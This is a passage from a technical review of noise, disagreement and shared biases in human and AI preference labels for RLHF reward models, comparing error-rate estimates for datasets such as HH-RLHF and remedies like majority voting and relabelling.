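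The calculation also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. When two annotators disagree about such a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is half the disagreement rate plus the share of pairs on which both are wrong. At 73% agreement, the first part is 13.5%, and the second is only 2.6% if errors are independent. The second part can be much larger if both annotators tend to make the same mistakes, so we can infer a minimum error rate from agreement but little about the maximum.

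Even the minimum error rate doesn't hold if people really want different things. Suppose that 84% of people prefer one response, 16% prefer the other, and everyone answers honestly. Two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, even though no label is wrong.

There is evidence for both explanations. On the summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing the comparisons. This suggests that when they disagreed, at least one of them had often missed something, although people can also talk each other into agreement.

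Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why annotators disagreed. They found opposing preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting ties and slight preferences. Response length contributed to 38% of these disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt contributed to about a fifth. Errors in a response, such as made-up facts, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. These shares imply that 5% to 6% of all pairs had a disagreement involving such an error. This estimate leaves out errors that every annotator missed, and the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately with each other.

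### Pooling people with different preferences

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats each of the others.

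Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The learned ranking is therefore B, A, C, which no annotator holds and which puts B above A although most annotators prefer A. If C were not in the data, A would come first. The 60% could also put A first by falsely ranking C above B, so otherwise honest annotators with strong views have a reason to misreport their preferences.

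Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find this a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 on average, but 80% of users would label the response without it as better. A developer who mistook this split for a 20% flip rate would remove the minority's preference as noise. Even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. The usual method does rank responses correctly, however, if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every response.

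HH-RLHF contains a known hidden context, because annotators judged helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, and one trained on all the labels did so in 25.1%. Their own method estimates a range of rewards for each response. Scoring responses by the low end of that range reduced that rate to 13.4% but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

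### When annotators contradict themselves

One person sometimes gives two answers to the same question, which differences between people can't explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured this in two datasets with 100-point ratings. In PRISM, annotators' scores differed by at least 15 points on 20% of near-duplicate items. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points although the two prompts meant the same thing, but this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

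Less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency favours permissive judgements. However, an annotator who rates almost everything as very harmful will also look consistent, so the result does not show that the stricter verdicts are right.

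Comparisons are also unstable when the preference is weak. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one response "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during the work systematically distort labels.

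### Errors that annotators share

The best-documented tendency shared by human and AI annotators is a preference for long answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, both crowdworkers and AI annotators preferred longer responses, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), concise answers won 11% of comparisons when people judged and 16% when GPT-4 did. Against reference answers of similar length, they won 30% and 28%. Longer answers may deserve to win if they contain more useful information, so these figures are not error rates. In one clear mistake, GPT-4 chose a padded answer to a simple question when people preferred the alternative.

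Annotators also reward answers that only look well supported. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The reward model trained on their labels scored a polished but inaccurate account of US elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". People wrote that example, so it was unlike the training data. The error may therefore not come from wrong labels.

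The evidence on how often flattery sways annotators is limited. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model classified the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Only 1.4% of the reasons mentioned sycophantic factors such as similarity to the prompt, and 5.9% mentioned style. But annotators may not notice or admit what influenced them.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4, when used as a judge, also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. AI judges can be more consistent than people without being more accurate. In *AlpacaFarm*, a GPT-4 annotator varied much less than the human annotators. But people preferred answers from the policy trained on human labels to a reference model's answers 55% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from the policy trained on GPT-4's labels.

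### Four estimates for one dataset

HH-RLHF shows how much an estimated error rate depends on the method.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare randomly chosen training pairs with similar pairs whose labels seemed to contradict them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the data and counted the labels that contradicted the models' average score. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives an even higher estimate.

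| Source | Compared with | Labels called wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | An AI judge | 14.9% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the same labels | About 25% |
| Anthropic's researchers | Their own judgement | About 37% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | An estimate of the noise | 39% |

Prediction accuracy limits how much of this can be random. If a share ε of the labels were flipped at random, no model could predict more than 1 − ε of them correctly. A model that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF predicted 68.5% of the test labels, so at most about 31.5% of those can be random flips. The estimate of 39% is therefore too high to be a random flip rate, assuming the training and test labels are about equally noisy. The same source's estimate of 48% for SHP is also too high, because the reward model in Gao and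 colleagues' table matched about 74% of SHP's labels. This limit does not apply to errors that annotators share, because a model can learn to predict those.

Song and colleagues also tested how far the result depends on the AI judge. Among 450 suspicious test pairs and their neighbours, Gemini flagged 191 labels as wrong. At least two of three AI judges confirmed 118 of these, and all three confirmed only 38. When all three rejected the human label, other language models also rejected it 87% to 95% of the time. The labels may have been wrong, or language models may tend to make the same judgements. The audit had no true labels to check against, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

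### Which error model fits

A constant flip rate is a poor fit for real preference labels, because agreement is lower on harder comparisons. If one response in each pair is better, the OpenAI researchers' figures imply an error rate of about 11% on the easiest comparisons and 23% on the hardest. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same trained policy. Developers collect the same kind of pair when they gather new labels on a policy's latest outputs, so those labels may be noisier than the original ones.

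Item-dependent noise fits better, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts part of it, since people should disagree more on close pairs. Anthropic's reward models for helpfulness very accurately predicted how often crowdworkers would prefer each response. But that doesn't show that the labels were right, because a reward model fitted to randomly flipped labels can predict those labels just as well.

Bukharin and colleagues assume that wrong labels are rare outliers. This assumption fits careless mistakes on clear pairs better than the routine disagreement in these audits. The bounds for a corrupted share α cover every kind of error, but κ is at least 4, so at α = 15% κα is at least 0.6, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

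The corrupt reward MDP, which gives each response a fixed error, captures a shared preference for length or polish better than any of these models. Real labels probably combine such fixed errors with individual mistakes that become more common as responses get closer in quality. No audit here measures how much each contributes.

### Whether more or better labels help

Using more annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes. For the OpenAI summaries, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators and researchers each erred independently on 17% of comparisons, the majority label would agree with researchers 78% of the time, so individual mistakes could explain most of the disagreement between annotators and researchers. Errors that both groups shared would not lower either measured agreement rate.

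But labeling the same pair repeatedly leaves fewer labels for new pairs. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule for random flips, at an error rate of 17%, three labels on three different pairs are worth about 1.3 clean labels, while the majority vote of three labels on one pair is worth about 0.7. OpenAI usually collected one label per pair to get through more comparisons. A small set of repeated pairs is still useful for measuring disagreement.

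Choosing better annotators has had mixed results. Removing annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve OpenAI's reward model, and removing low-confidence labels made it worse. Wang, Zeng and colleagues hired people with relevant degrees or work experience for science and programming questions, but their agreement was about the same as on general questions. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since experts can agree just as often while making fewer mistakes.

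Asking annotators a clearer question may be a cheaper way to increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when crowdworkers judged them separately, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. Separate judgments also remove a hidden context, because annotators no longer decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Relabelling helps when it targets suspicious pairs, though the gains can be small. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the 20% of labels their reward models contradicted most did more harm than good, and that reversing those labels made them useful. They used validation data that GPT-4 had cleaned, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. Song and colleagues used an AI judge to repair suspicious training labels, which raised accuracy on the original human test labels from 68.5% to 69.0%, in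 one training run per dataset. Deleting the suspicious pairs instead, which required no judge, gave 68.8%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also improved its reward model by relabelling discarded pairs, but did not get satisfactory results from automatic curation without human annotators.
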